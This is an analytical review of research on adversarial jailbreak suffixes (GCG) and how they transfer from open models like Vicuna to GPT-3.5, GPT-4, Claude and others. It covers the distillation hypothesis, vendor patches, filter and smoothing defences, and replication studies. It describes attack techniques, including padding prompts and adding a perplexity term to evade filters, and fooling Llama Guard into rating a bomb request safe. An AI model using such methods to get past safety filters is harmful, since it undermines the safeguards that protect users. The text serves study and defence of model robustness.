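Zou and colleagues warned against concluding from the table that Anthropic had made its models far safer than OpenAI had. They argued that Vicuna is in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT, so it is not surprising that an attack optimized on Vicuna works well on ChatGPT. Anthropic's models might look more robust only because nobody had tried an attack optimized on a model distilled from Claude.

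The argument extends Papernot and colleagues' substitute-model attack to chatbots, except that the attackers used a copy of ChatGPT that the Vicuna team had trained for other reasons. If the hypothesis is right, a vendor's system can become more vulnerable whenever someone publishes a model trained on its outputs, even if the vendor changes nothing.

Zou and colleagues proposed a test: create similarly distilled versions of Claude, GPT-4 and other models, and see whether the attack success rate improves.

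Zou and colleagues offered a second explanation that doesn't depend on distillation. Their suffixes worked to some extent on Bard and Claude, which probably differ a good deal from Vicuna in design and training. Perhaps any language models trained on similar text share some weaknesses. They cite a similar theory from research on images, which holds that classifiers rely partly on features that predict the right label but that a tiny change can disrupt. Different networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features, and an attack on one then works on the others. Both explanations could be true, and the question is how much each contributes.

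### How well the hypothesis fits the table

The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from the suffix optimized only on Vicuna. It worked for about a third of requests on both GPT models, 2.6% on Claude 1 and none on Claude 2. This fits the hypothesis, under which the GPT models should be the most vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

If the distillation hypothesis is right, GPT-3.5 should also be more vulnerable than GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 only about two weeks before Vicuna came out, so most of the shared conversations in Vicuna's training data probably came from GPT-3.5. In the best-of-four row, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4. But that row mixes suffixes from different sources and depends heavily on the joined suffix, which GPT-4 often failed to understand. The effect of imitation should be clearest with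 the Vicuna-only suffix, which succeeded 133 times on GPT-3.5 and 134 times on GPT-4. GPT-4 complied with more of the requests when asked directly, however. After subtracting those, the suffix raised compliance somewhat more on GPT-3.5, by 32.5 percentage points compared with 26.5 on GPT-4.

PaLM 2 is the obvious difficulty for the distillation hypothesis. Vicuna did not learn from Google's models, yet the Vicuna-only suffix reached 31.7% on PaLM 2, nearly the same as on the GPT models. This objection is weaker than it looks because the figure allows eight tries, so the success rate per answer could be as low as 5% or as high as 30%. A rate of 5% would put PaLM 2 much closer to Claude 1 than to GPT-3.5, as expected under the hypothesis, while 30% would be a clear counterexample. The suffix did have some effect, because the rate for the request alone was zero. Some transfer therefore took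 place without imitation, but the published figure does not show whether it was as strong as the transfer to GPT-3.5.

On Claude 1, neither of the two suffixes optimized only on Vicuna succeeded more than 2.6% of the time, but the suffix optimized on both Vicuna and Guanaco reached 37.6%, higher than its 29.1% on GPT-4. Imitation of Claude cannot explain the increase, because Guanaco's training data came from volunteers and had no special connection with Claude.

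A suffix optimized on Vicuna alone may rely partly on patterns that Vicuna learned from ChatGPT. To work on Guanaco as well, a suffix would have to depend on something more general, which might then also work on Claude. This explanation is consistent with the distillation hypothesis. But if it were complete, we would expect the more general suffix to lose some of its advantage on GPT-3.5, and the success rate there rose from 34.3% to 47.4%. Using more source models may simply produce better suffixes.

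Chance could also explain the jump on Claude 1, and it could play a larger part than the size of the test suggests. With 388 requests, the rate for a given suffix has a margin of error of about five points if the requests are independent. They are not entirely independent, since Meade and colleagues point out that 25 of the original AdvBench instructions contain the word "bomb". A more serious problem is that only one suffix came from the run with Guanaco, and two runs of GCG with the same settings can give very different results. When Meade and colleagues optimized three suffixes on a pair of Llama 2 chat models, two of the three failed to draw a single harmful answer on AdvBench from those same models. Finding out whether the jump on Claude 1 came from one lucky suffix would have taken a dozen runs with and without Guanaco.

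The high success rates on Pythia and Falcon show that suffixes can work on unrelated models, since neither model derives from LLaMA or was built to imitate ChatGPT. But these results are weaker evidence than they appear. Pythia is a plain language model that its developers released for research, without safety training. The "Sure, here's" instruction alone succeeded on it nearly 100% of the time, so the suffixes could barely raise the success rate. The Falcon result is somewhat more informative, because the suffixes beat that instruction by a wide margin.

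Some of the suffixes were partly readable, but the readable text can account for only a small share of the transfer, unless the surrounding gibberish somehow made it more persuasive. One suffix contained a garbled English instruction to restate the request with an affirmative word in front, which is close to what the search was optimizing for. Any chatbot that follows instructions might obey such a suffix, whether or not it resembles Vicuna internally. But the "Sure, here's" baseline, which gave the instruction in clear English, worked for only 5.7% of requests on GPT-3.5 and for none on Claude or PaLM 2.

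### Relatedness and weakness

GPT-3.5 was the target most closely related to Vicuna, but it may also have been an easy target for any jailbreak. Even if the table matched the hypothesis perfectly, an experiment in which all the suffixes come from Vicuna, or from Vicuna and Guanaco together, couldn't distinguish these two explanations.

Some evidence suggests that the GPT models were easier targets. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests when asked directly and with 13.1% after the "Sure, here's" instruction, which was not optimized on Vicuna. Both Claude models and PaLM 2 complied with none in either case. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that open models differ in how susceptible they are even to suffixes optimized on those same models. Differences in the strength of safety training could therefore produce results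 like those of 2023 even if imitation played no part.

A content filter probably does not explain Claude's low rates in the table. Zou and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's chat page seemed to block some prompts before they reached the model, but this filter did not apply to the Claude API. They probably used the API for the table, because they set the temperature for the Claude models, which chat pages do not normally allow.

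The problem is easier to see in symbols. As a simplification, suppose that the success rate of a suffix from source $s$ on target $t$ is a sum of three parts:

$$R_{s,t} = a_s + w_t + d_{s,t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the general strength of suffixes from source $s$, $w_t$ is the general weakness of target $t$, and $d_{s,t}$ is the extra success due to the relation between that source and target. The distillation hypothesis is a claim about $d_{s,t}$. With Vicuna as the only source, $a_s$ is the same for every target, so GPT-3.5 and Claude differ only in the sum $w_t + d_{s,t}$, and more data from Vicuna can't separate the two terms.

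A second source with a different teacher solves this. Let $V$ be Vicuna, $K$ a similar model trained on Claude's answers, $G$ the target GPT-3.5 and $C$ the target Claude. Then compute

$$D = (R_{V,G} - R_{K,G}) - (R_{V,C} - R_{K,C})$$

The general strengths and weaknesses cancel, so $D$ contains only the $d$ terms. $D$ is positive if each source does relatively better on its own teacher. The test Zou and colleagues proposed would supply the data if the researchers also tried the Claude-trained source on GPT-3.5. If they tested it only on Claude, a higher success rate could just mean that the new source produces stronger suffixes in general.

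### A source model trained on Claude's answers

In the December 2023 revision of the paper, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs and compared them with suffixes from other sources. Suffixes from the Claude-trained models had the highest success rate.

The figure shows the average rate over a suite of black-box models, so we can't tell from it whether the gain came from Claude, even though it looks at first like a positive result for the proposed test. The invented example below illustrates the problem, using rates for a Vicuna suffix close to the real ones and two possible results for a Claude-trained source.

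| Source | Rate on GPT-3.5 | Rate on Claude | Average | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 34% | 3% | 18.5% | – |
| Claude-trained, stronger on everything | 44% | 13% | 28.5% | 0 |
| Claude-trained, stronger on its teacher only | 24% | 33% | 28.5% | 40 |

The average rises by ten points in both cases, although the teacher has a large effect in one and none in the other.

Either case is plausible. The Vicuna-only suffix almost never worked on the two Claude models, so transfer to them had plenty of room to improve, and using a copy of Claude may have improved it. But Claude was also the hardest of the commercial models to jailbreak, and a model trained on its answers may have learned to refuse more firmly than Vicuna does. A suffix that overcomes firmer refusals could work better on every target. The result therefore suggests that the choice of teacher matters for how well a source model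 works, which is useful to an attacker, but it is not evidence of a special link between a student and its own teacher.

The average counts against one strong version of the hypothesis, that imitation of ChatGPT is the main reason these suffixes transferred at all. If that were true, replacing ChatGPT with Claude as the teacher should have sharply reduced transfer to the GPT models. If the suite included enough GPT models, that drop would have been hard to offset with gains on other models.

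### Longer searches and lower transfer

Zou and colleagues also tracked transfer during the run that used both Vicuna and Guanaco. In the first half of the run, the loss on the four source models dropped sharply and the success rate on black-box models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate began to fall. The researchers describe this as a sign of overfitting, in which the jailbreaks fit the source models so closely that they work less well on other models.

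The search seems to first find weaknesses that many chatbots share and later exploit peculiarities of the four source models. The researchers kept the suffix with the lowest loss, so the rates in their table may be lower than those that earlier suffixes from the same runs would have achieved. An attacker could not have identified any better suffixes from the loss alone and would have had to test candidates on another model.

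Overfitting provides another way to check the distillation hypothesis. If Vicuna inherited many of ChatGPT's peculiarities, transfer success should decline less on the GPT models than on Claude or PaLM 2 late in the optimization run, because a suffix that exploits Vicuna's peculiarities would often exploit ChatGPT's too. If the decline is equally steep on all of these models, the later steps of the search are probably exploiting features that come from LLaMA or the details of fine-tuning and have little to do with ChatGPT.

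*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that GCG suffixes are inherently universal and transferable, even when the search uses only one model and one harmful request. This does not show whether a model becomes a better source of transferable suffixes by copying the target's outputs. Answering that question requires controlled experiments. Angell and colleagues later ran them on open models, where they could measure transfer before and after distilling a chosen target.

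## Patches and repeated measurements, August 2023 to 2024

After July 2023, chatbot developers stopped the suffixes printed in newspapers from working, but new ones still worked. In tests published in 2024, newly optimized suffixes got OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to answer more than half of a set of harmful requests. The same version answered about a third of them without any attack, so the raw rate overstates the suffixes' effect.

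### Disclosure and the companies' statements

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing their paper on Thursday, 27 July 2023. The companies had little time to react. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. The researchers published some of their suffixes and withheld others to limit misuse.

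None of the three companies announced a specific fix. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told the Times that the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and had more work to do. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal, a spokesman for Google, said Bard already had important guardrails "like the ones posited by this research" and that Google would keep improving them.

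OpenAI was a little more specific, telling Fast Company for *Computer scientists claim to have discovered ‘unlimited’ ways to jailbreak ChatGPT* that it was developing "a general and agile way to fix model weaknesses" that new attacks reveal. This sounds like a change to the model itself, but OpenAI did not describe the method or say whether it had been used against suffixes.

### What the companies changed

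The simplest response is to reject any prompt that contains a published suffix. According to Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, developers updated their chatbots so that the published prompts no longer affected them. In a talk titled *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), one of Zou's co-authors, guessed that the companies had only added a text-search pattern for the exact string that appeared in the press, probably because so many people were pasting it in.

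Blocking a specific suffix does not stop new ones, and GCG can produce them indefinitely. In a December 2023 talk, Kolter asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, how to hot-wire a car. He said it would always refuse the plain request. When he added a suffix other than the one printed in newspapers, it wrote the tutorial on the first try. He said the attack usually worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to attack.

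Filters are a more general defence. An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer. Kolter said that his team's attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT about two months before the talk. ChatGPT would begin to answer, then stop and refuse. He inferred that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with normal use, but he could not confirm this. This behaviour fits an output filter, since an input filter would have stopped the request before ChatGPT wrote anything.

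Filters at Anthropic and Google are better documented. In *HarmBench*, a large comparison of attacks, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report that the APIs for Claude 1, Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Google's Gemini Pro had filters that users could not remove. They call these a system-level defence, which could mean checks on prompts, answers or both. In July 2023, the filter on Anthropic's chat page did not apply to the API, so Anthropic may have extended it before the *HarmBench* tests.

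The last option is to retrain the model, but no company described retraining against suffixes in its statements at the time. Kolter suspected that Anthropic had changed something in Claude 2 and then made the same change to Claude 1, which had become much more robust. His team could still break it with some manual work.

Mazeika and colleagues' data provide indirect evidence that OpenAI retrained GPT-3.5 against jailbreak templates written by people, such as those that tell the chatbot to play a character without rules. These templates worked on 25.9% of requests with the June 2023 version and on 2.7% with the November version. The November version complied with 35.0% of the same requests when asked plainly, so adding a well-known template made it much less likely to comply. Mazeika and colleagues knew of no filters in OpenAI's API, so OpenAI probably trained the model to recognize the templates.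 The success rate of GCG suffixes did not fall in the same way.

### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes are mostly gibberish, and a language model can measure how unusual a text is. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens that actually occur. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, its logarithm is

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt if its perplexity is above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so that the filter would reject a request only because of its added suffix.

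An attacker can lower a prompt's average by adding ordinary text. Suppose the threshold is 5, a 15-token request averages 3 per token, and a 20-token suffix averages 10. Together they average 7, so the filter rejects the prompt. If the attacker adds 200 tokens of ordinary prose that average 3, the whole prompt averages 3.6 and passes. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and rejects it if any chunk exceeds the threshold. Padding does not help against this filter because some chunks still consist entirely of gibberish.

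Both filters caught practically every suffix in tests with five open chatbots. But the windowed filter also rejected about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 15% when Vicuna calculated the perplexity. Because attacks are rare, such a filter would mostly block ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a filter that rejects 9% of ordinary prompts would block about 900 of them for every attack. Jain and colleagues consider this untenable for a filter on its own and suggest sending suspicious prompts to other defences. Kolter likewise cited the burden on ordinary users as the reason for the supposed removal of ChatGPT's moderation model.

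### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A suffix works because of its exact tokens, so small changes can break it. SmoothLLM, a defence that four members of Chao's team had developed earlier, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether most of the answers comply and returns one from the majority. Chao and colleagues used ten copies and changed 10% of the characters in each. A person can still read a request with that many changes, but a suffix of a hundred characters would contain about ten errors.

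The vote magnifies the effect. If the attack survives in each copy with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, it wins a majority of the ten with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{10-k}$$

A suffix that survives in 70% of the copies ($\alpha = 0.7$) gets through about 85% of the time, but the rate falls to only 0.6% for one that survives in 20% ($\alpha = 0.2$). The defense requires ten runs of the model for each prompt.

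Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before passing it to Vicuna, which cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for plain harmful requests. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10%. They also tested a milder defense that split the prompt into smaller tokens than usual without changing the text. This reduced the attack's success rate only to 52% and made Vicuna somewhat more likely to comply with plain harmful requests.

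### Why tests with fixed prompts overstate a defence

Chao and colleagues compared SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter on prompts from GCG and from PAIR, whose prompts are readable text.

| Attack and target | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna-13B | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| GCG, GPT-4 | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR, Vicuna-13B | 88% | 39% | 81% |
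| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 48% | 25% | 40% |

The defences stopped nearly all GCG attacks. However, the researchers generated every prompt against an undefended model and only then tested it on the defended one. An attacker who knew about a filter would also optimize the prompt to get past it. The results therefore apply to someone who pastes in an old suffix, and they give an upper limit on how well the defences would work against a more determined attacker.

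Jain and colleagues tried such an adaptive attack by adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, nearly all suffixes passed the simple filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and the attack became weaker. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate without a filter from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. If passing the filter and jailbreaking the model were independent, about one attempt in six would do both. GCG is evidently bad at optimizing for two goals at once, but a better optimizer could remove that limitation. Less than two months after Jain and colleagues' paper, Sicheng Zhu and colleagues published a method that, according to Science News, produces intelligible attack text that passes perplexity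 tests.

Attackers can also target the other defences. Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made a paraphrasing model repeat a ten-token suffix exactly, but they needed the model's weights to find it. On the day Meta released Llama Guard, Kolter ran GCG on it and found a string that made it classify a request for bomb-making instructions as safe. He said the string worked for anything else too.

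Science News reports on a defence by Aounon Kumar and colleagues that comes with a guarantee. It systematically deletes tokens from the prompt and checks what remains. If an attacker has only added text to a harmful request, one of the deletions leaves the original request, which the system can recognize. The procedure is slow on long prompts, and the guarantee does not cover reworded requests.

Training a model to resist suffixes can also work. Jain and colleagues mixed harmful prompts written by people into a model's fine-tuning data, but GCG still succeeded about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG throughout training and taught the model to refuse requests containing the suffixes GCG found. A new GCG search against the finished model succeeded on none of the 200 requests, compared with 90.5% for a similar model without this training. PAIR, which produces readable jailbreaks,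 still succeeded on 57.5%. A vendor could therefore have trained its models to resist GCG and left them vulnerable to readable jailbreaks.

### Transfer rates by model version

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attacks on 33 models. Their 200 "standard" behaviours are plain requests similar to those in AdvBench, and the rates below cover only these. For the transfer attack, they ran GCG on four source models at once, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 Chat. Only the two Vicuna models are imitation models, so success on GPT-3.5 in this test does not necessarily come from imitation.

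Chao and colleagues used a single model, Vicuna-13B v1.5, to optimize a separate suffix for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. They tried only the 56 suffixes that had worked on Vicuna on the closed models, so their 57% success rate on GPT-3.5 corresponds to about 32 of the 100 requests.

| Model version | Suffix (Mazeika) | Request alone (Mazeika) | Difference in points | Suffix from Vicuna-13B (Chao) |
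|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 45.6% | 16.5% | 29.1 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 55.8% | 35.0% | 20.8 | 57% |
| GPT-4 0613 | 14.0% | 10.0% | 4.0 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 21.0% | 7.0% | 14.0 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo 0125 | – | – | – | 4% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | – | – | – | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 11.0% | 1.5% | 9.5 | – |
| Claude 2 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 | – |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1 | 0% |
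| Gemini Pro | 15.6% | 11.5% | 4.1 | 4% |

The numbers after OpenAI's model names are dates. The 0613 versions are from June 2023, the month before the disclosure, and the 1106 versions are from November. Mazeika and colleagues tested all of them with the same suffixes, requests and judge, so their results are the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of OpenAI's response. They show no sign of a general fix, since the success rate went up on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

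This comparison would miss a patch that blocked only the published strings, because Mazeika and colleagues used their own suffixes, or one that filtered only the ChatGPT website, because they tested through the API.

### Subtracting the direct requests

The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 16.5% of the harmful requests when asked directly and 45.6% with the suffix, a gain of 29.1 points. The November version answered 35.0% directly and 55.8% with the suffix, a gain of 20.8 points. The success rate with the suffix rose by about ten points between the two versions, even though the suffix's own effect fell by about eight, because the model had become more likely to answer harmful requests in general.

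The gain fell partly because a suffix can make a difference only where the model would otherwise refuse, and the November version of GPT-3.5 refused fewer requests. As a share of the requests each version refused without a suffix, the gain hardly changed, from 35% (29.1 / 83.5) in June to 32% (20.8 / 65.0) in November.

GPT-4 moved in the opposite direction. Its direct-request rate fell from 10.0% to 7.0%, but its rate with the suffix rose from 14.0% to 21.0%, so the suffix's added effect grew from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points. Direct requests alone would have suggested that the newer model was safer, even though it was considerably worse at resisting suffixes.

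With 200 requests, each rate has a margin of error of several points, so the eight-point fall for GPT-3.5 could be largely due to chance. The ten-point rise for GPT-4 is less likely to be due to chance because rates near zero vary less from sample to sample.

The subtraction also gives only a net effect, since a suffix can confuse a model that would otherwise have complied. For example, Mazeika and colleagues tested 100 "contextual" behaviours, which come with background text. The November GPT-3.5 complied with 62.0% of them when asked directly and 54.5% with a suffix, while the June GPT-4 complied with 52.0% and 47.5%.

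Chao and colleagues' table of transfer rates has no direct-request baseline. When they defended GPT-3.5 with SmoothLLM, which breaks the suffix but leaves the request mostly legible, the success rate dropped to 0%. This suggests that GPT-3.5 rarely complied with these requests without a working suffix. If so, the attack caused most of the 57% success rate. The same version of GPT-3.5 answered 35.0% of Mazeika and colleagues' requests directly, but the two groups used different requests and judges, which could explain the discrepancy.

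### Why the figures do not form a time series

GPT-3.5's rates for a single suffix are higher for later models: 34.3% for March 2023 with the Vicuna-only suffix, 45.6% for June and 55.8% for November. But the March rate comes from a different test than the other two, and almost everything else about the experiments changed between 2023 and 2024.

| | Zou and colleagues | Mazeika and colleagues | Chao and colleagues |
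|---|---|---|---|
| Source models | Original Vicuna, in some runs also Guanaco | Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 Chat | Vicuna-13B v1.5 |
| Suffixes | Universal; best one or best of four | Universal; average success | One per request, if it worked on Vicuna |
| Requests | 388 from AdvBench | 200 from HarmBench | Up to 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Judge | Set phrases in the answer | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | Llama Guard |
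| GPT-3.5 version | 0301 | 0613 and 1106 | 1106 |

The source models are both called Vicuna, but the original is a fine-tuned LLaMA and v1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2. A suffix optimized on one may therefore exploit weaknesses that the other lacks.

The requests differ in variety as well as number. Mazeika and colleagues removed repeated requests from earlier benchmarks and counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, so a suffix that works well for one common topic can succeed dozens of times. The choice of requests also affects how often a model complies when asked directly. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of Zou and colleagues' requests in 2023 and 16.5% of those in HarmBench, but the increase may reflect the different requests more than a change in the model.

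The choice of judge may affect the measured success rate most. On standard behaviours, the phrase-matching rule used with AdvBench agreed with human labels 71% of the time, compared with 95% for Mazeika and colleagues' classifier. They also tested both judges on harmless answers to unrelated instructions. Their classifier judged 98% of these correctly, while the phrase-matching rule judged only 28% correctly and counted the rest as jailbreaks. When a judge looks for set phrases, the number of tokens the model generates can also change the success rate by up to 30%. Mazeika and colleagues generated 512 tokens, and Chao and colleagues generated 150.

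API filters add further uncertainty to the Claude and Gemini rates, which measure the whole system and not just the model. The suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco had reached 37.6% on Claude 1 in 2023, and Mazeika and colleagues measured 11.0%. This drop is consistent with Kolter's suspicion that Anthropic had strengthened the model, but a filter, a stricter judge or a less effective suffix could also have caused it.

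The March 2023 versions would have linked the two periods. Mazeika and colleagues left them out because OpenAI had not guaranteed to keep them available past June 2024.

### Imitation and weakness in the newer data

Mazeika and colleagues' results are strong evidence that transfer depends heavily on how weak the target is. They optimized their suffixes using gradients from two Vicuna models and two Llama 2 Chat models. The suffixes worked on 83.7% and 71.8% of requests on the Vicuna models but only 16.8% and 13.0% on the Llama 2 models. The rate on GPT-3.5 was three or four times as high as on the Llama 2 models. This difference must be due in good part to GPT-3.5's weaker defences, because GPT-3.5 cannot be more similar to the Llama 2 models than they are to themselves.

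GPT-3.5 also did not stand out among weaker targets, as it should have if imitation were the main cause. The suffixes added 28 to 50 points on five Chinese open models from the Qwen and Baichuan 2 families, compared with 29.1 and 20.8 on the two versions of GPT-3.5. The developers of Qwen and Baichuan 2 did not build them as copies of ChatGPT, though some ChatGPT text could have entered their training data.

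Chao and colleagues' results fit the distillation hypothesis better. Their GCG suffixes from Vicuna worked on 57% of requests on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. GPT-3.5's general weakness does not fully explain this gap, because the gap was much smaller for PAIR's readable prompts, also developed on Vicuna, which worked on 52% of requests on GPT-3.5, 27% on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini. GCG was thus particularly effective on GPT-3.5, which was probably Vicuna's main teacher. Alternatively, GPT-4 and Gemini may have been better at ignoring gibberish, whichever model it came from.

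In his December 2023 talk, Kolter said that distillation could play a part, but that it did not explain why the suffixes worked so well on other models. He thought the most likely explanation was similar pretraining data.

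## Replications in 2024 and the role of safety training

In 2024, Meade and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment with newly optimized suffixes and 13 open chatbots. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna again worked on GPT-3.5, but they had no effect on Google's Gemma-7B, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, a chatbot from a smaller project. These three models had all been trained with preference optimization.

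An alternative to the distillation hypothesis is that a target's safety training determines how easily a suffix jailbreaks it, regardless of its relation to the source model. This explains the resistance of Llama 2 and Claude 2 without reference to imitation. It less easily explains the vulnerability of GPT-3.5, which also had preference training.

### New suffixes on thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues ran GCG with the 2023 settings for suffix length, shortlist and number of candidates. They took 50 varied requests from AdvBench and optimized each suffix on 25 of them. For each source model or group of source models, they ran three independent searches and kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each. They used Llama Guard to judge the first 64 tokens of each answer.

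Their measure was the increase in the attack success rate over the direct-request baseline:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{request alone}})$$

They averaged the gain over the three suffixes. Each suffix was tested on 25 requests, giving 75 answers in total, so an average gain of 1.3 points is one extra harmful answer. Negative differences count as zero, so a gain this small can easily be noise.

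The table gives the gains, in percentage points, for the three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. The gains were measured on the 25 requests used in the search. The Vicuna models were version 1.5, which is based on Llama 2.

| Target | Request alone | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B and 13B | Both Vicunas and both Guanacos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-7B | 32% | 25.3 | 32.0 | 38.7 |
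| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Starling-7B-β | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 1.3 | 37.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The GPT-3.5 result reproduces the 2023 finding, at least for suffixes optimized on several models. The GPT-4 result does not reproduce the earlier finding that a suffix optimized on Vicuna worked on about a third of requests to the March 2023 version. Meade and colleagues draw few conclusions from either model, because OpenAI could have patched them or added filters without saying so.

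Optimizing on the resistant models did not produce suffixes that worked more widely. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat gained 29.3 points on that model and nothing on the 13-billion-parameter version. Suffixes optimized on the larger model gained only 4.0 points on it and nothing on the smaller one. Both models come from the same developer and release, so the suffixes should have transferred between them if similarity between models were enough.

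Searching on both Llama 2 models at once did better, with average gains of 18.7 points on the smaller model and 12.0 on the larger. But only one of the three resulting suffixes worked at all, so it must have gained about 56 points on the smaller model and 36 on the larger. A group that ran three searches and published only the best result would have reported that GCG breaks Llama 2 about half the time.

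Much of the apparent conflict with the 2023 paper comes from this difference in reporting. Zou and colleagues reported the best of several suffixes. Meade and colleagues tested whether most runs of GCG yield a good suffix and whether a suffix from one source model works on most other models. They found that neither was true, but they don't deny that transferable suffixes exist. The average over several runs is a better guide to why suffixes transfer, because one lucky suffix can make any source model look unusually effective.

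The 2025 revision of the paper reports similar trouble reproducing the published success rates of two other automatic attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN. BEAST's published rate on Vicuna-7B was 95% for the requests used in the search, but the replication averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of about 25 points across three suffixes. AutoDAN's rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 98% to 47% in the replication, while its rate on Guanaco-7B rose from 71% to 97%.

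### The same suffixes under two judges

Meade and colleagues scored their suffixes with Llama Guard and also with the keyword judge from Zou and colleagues, which checks for stock refusal phrases. The suffixes, requests and models were the same in both cases, so any difference between the two sets of results comes from the judge.

| Source | Target | Gain, Llama Guard | Gain, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
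| Vicuna-7B | itself | 65.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | itself | 29.3 | 44.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | itself | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-2B | itself | 50.7 | 42.7 |
| Starling-7B-β | GPT-3.5 | 28.0 | 54.7 |
| Both Vicunas | GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 48.0 |
| Both Vicunas and both Guanacos | GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 42.7 |

The keyword judge usually gives the higher figure, and for the Starling suffixes on GPT-3.5 it nearly doubles the gain. A sample answer in the paper shows how this happens. When asked how to steal from a store, Starling-7B-β began a guide on how to *avoid* theft. The keyword judge would count this harmless answer as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase.

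The keyword judge also makes errors in the other direction, which may be why two of the rows go down. Its list of phrases includes "illegal", "unethical", "OpenAI" and even "Hello!", so it counts a refusal even when a model gives full instructions and then warns that they are illegal. Llama Guard misses many answers that human experts count as jailbreaks, so the true gains for many of these rows may well be higher than the Llama Guard figures.

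The choice of judge does not change the most important results. Under the keyword judge, no suffix from another source raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the largest increase on GPT-4 was 2.7 points. Judges disagree about garbled or half-compliant answers, which a model that always refuses does not produce.

Some very high transfer rates may overstate the effect of the suffixes. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that universal suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on 87% of held-out requests to Mistral, an open model. Its judge also counts any answer without a denial phrase as a success, so the 87% includes harmless answers and requests that Mistral would have answered without a suffix. The gain as Meade and colleagues measure it could be much smaller.

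### Transfer between sizes of Vicuna

Vicuna models of different sizes were trained on the same ChatGPT conversations, so suffixes should transfer easily between them. Zou and colleagues had found that suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on the larger models. But in Meade and colleagues' tests, suffixes from Vicuna-7B gained 2.7 points on Vicuna-13B, and suffixes from Vicuna-13B gained nothing on Vicuna-7B.

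Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, found a similar break between sizes in an older version, Vicuna 1.3. Their task was easier than pure transfer because the attacker could query the target for its output probabilities and took only the gradients from another model. Gradients from the 7B model still worked poorly on larger models, as did gradients from the 13B model on the 7B one. Gradients transferred between the 13B and 33B models lost almost none of their effectiveness. They infer that the two larger models resemble each other more than either resembles the smallest.

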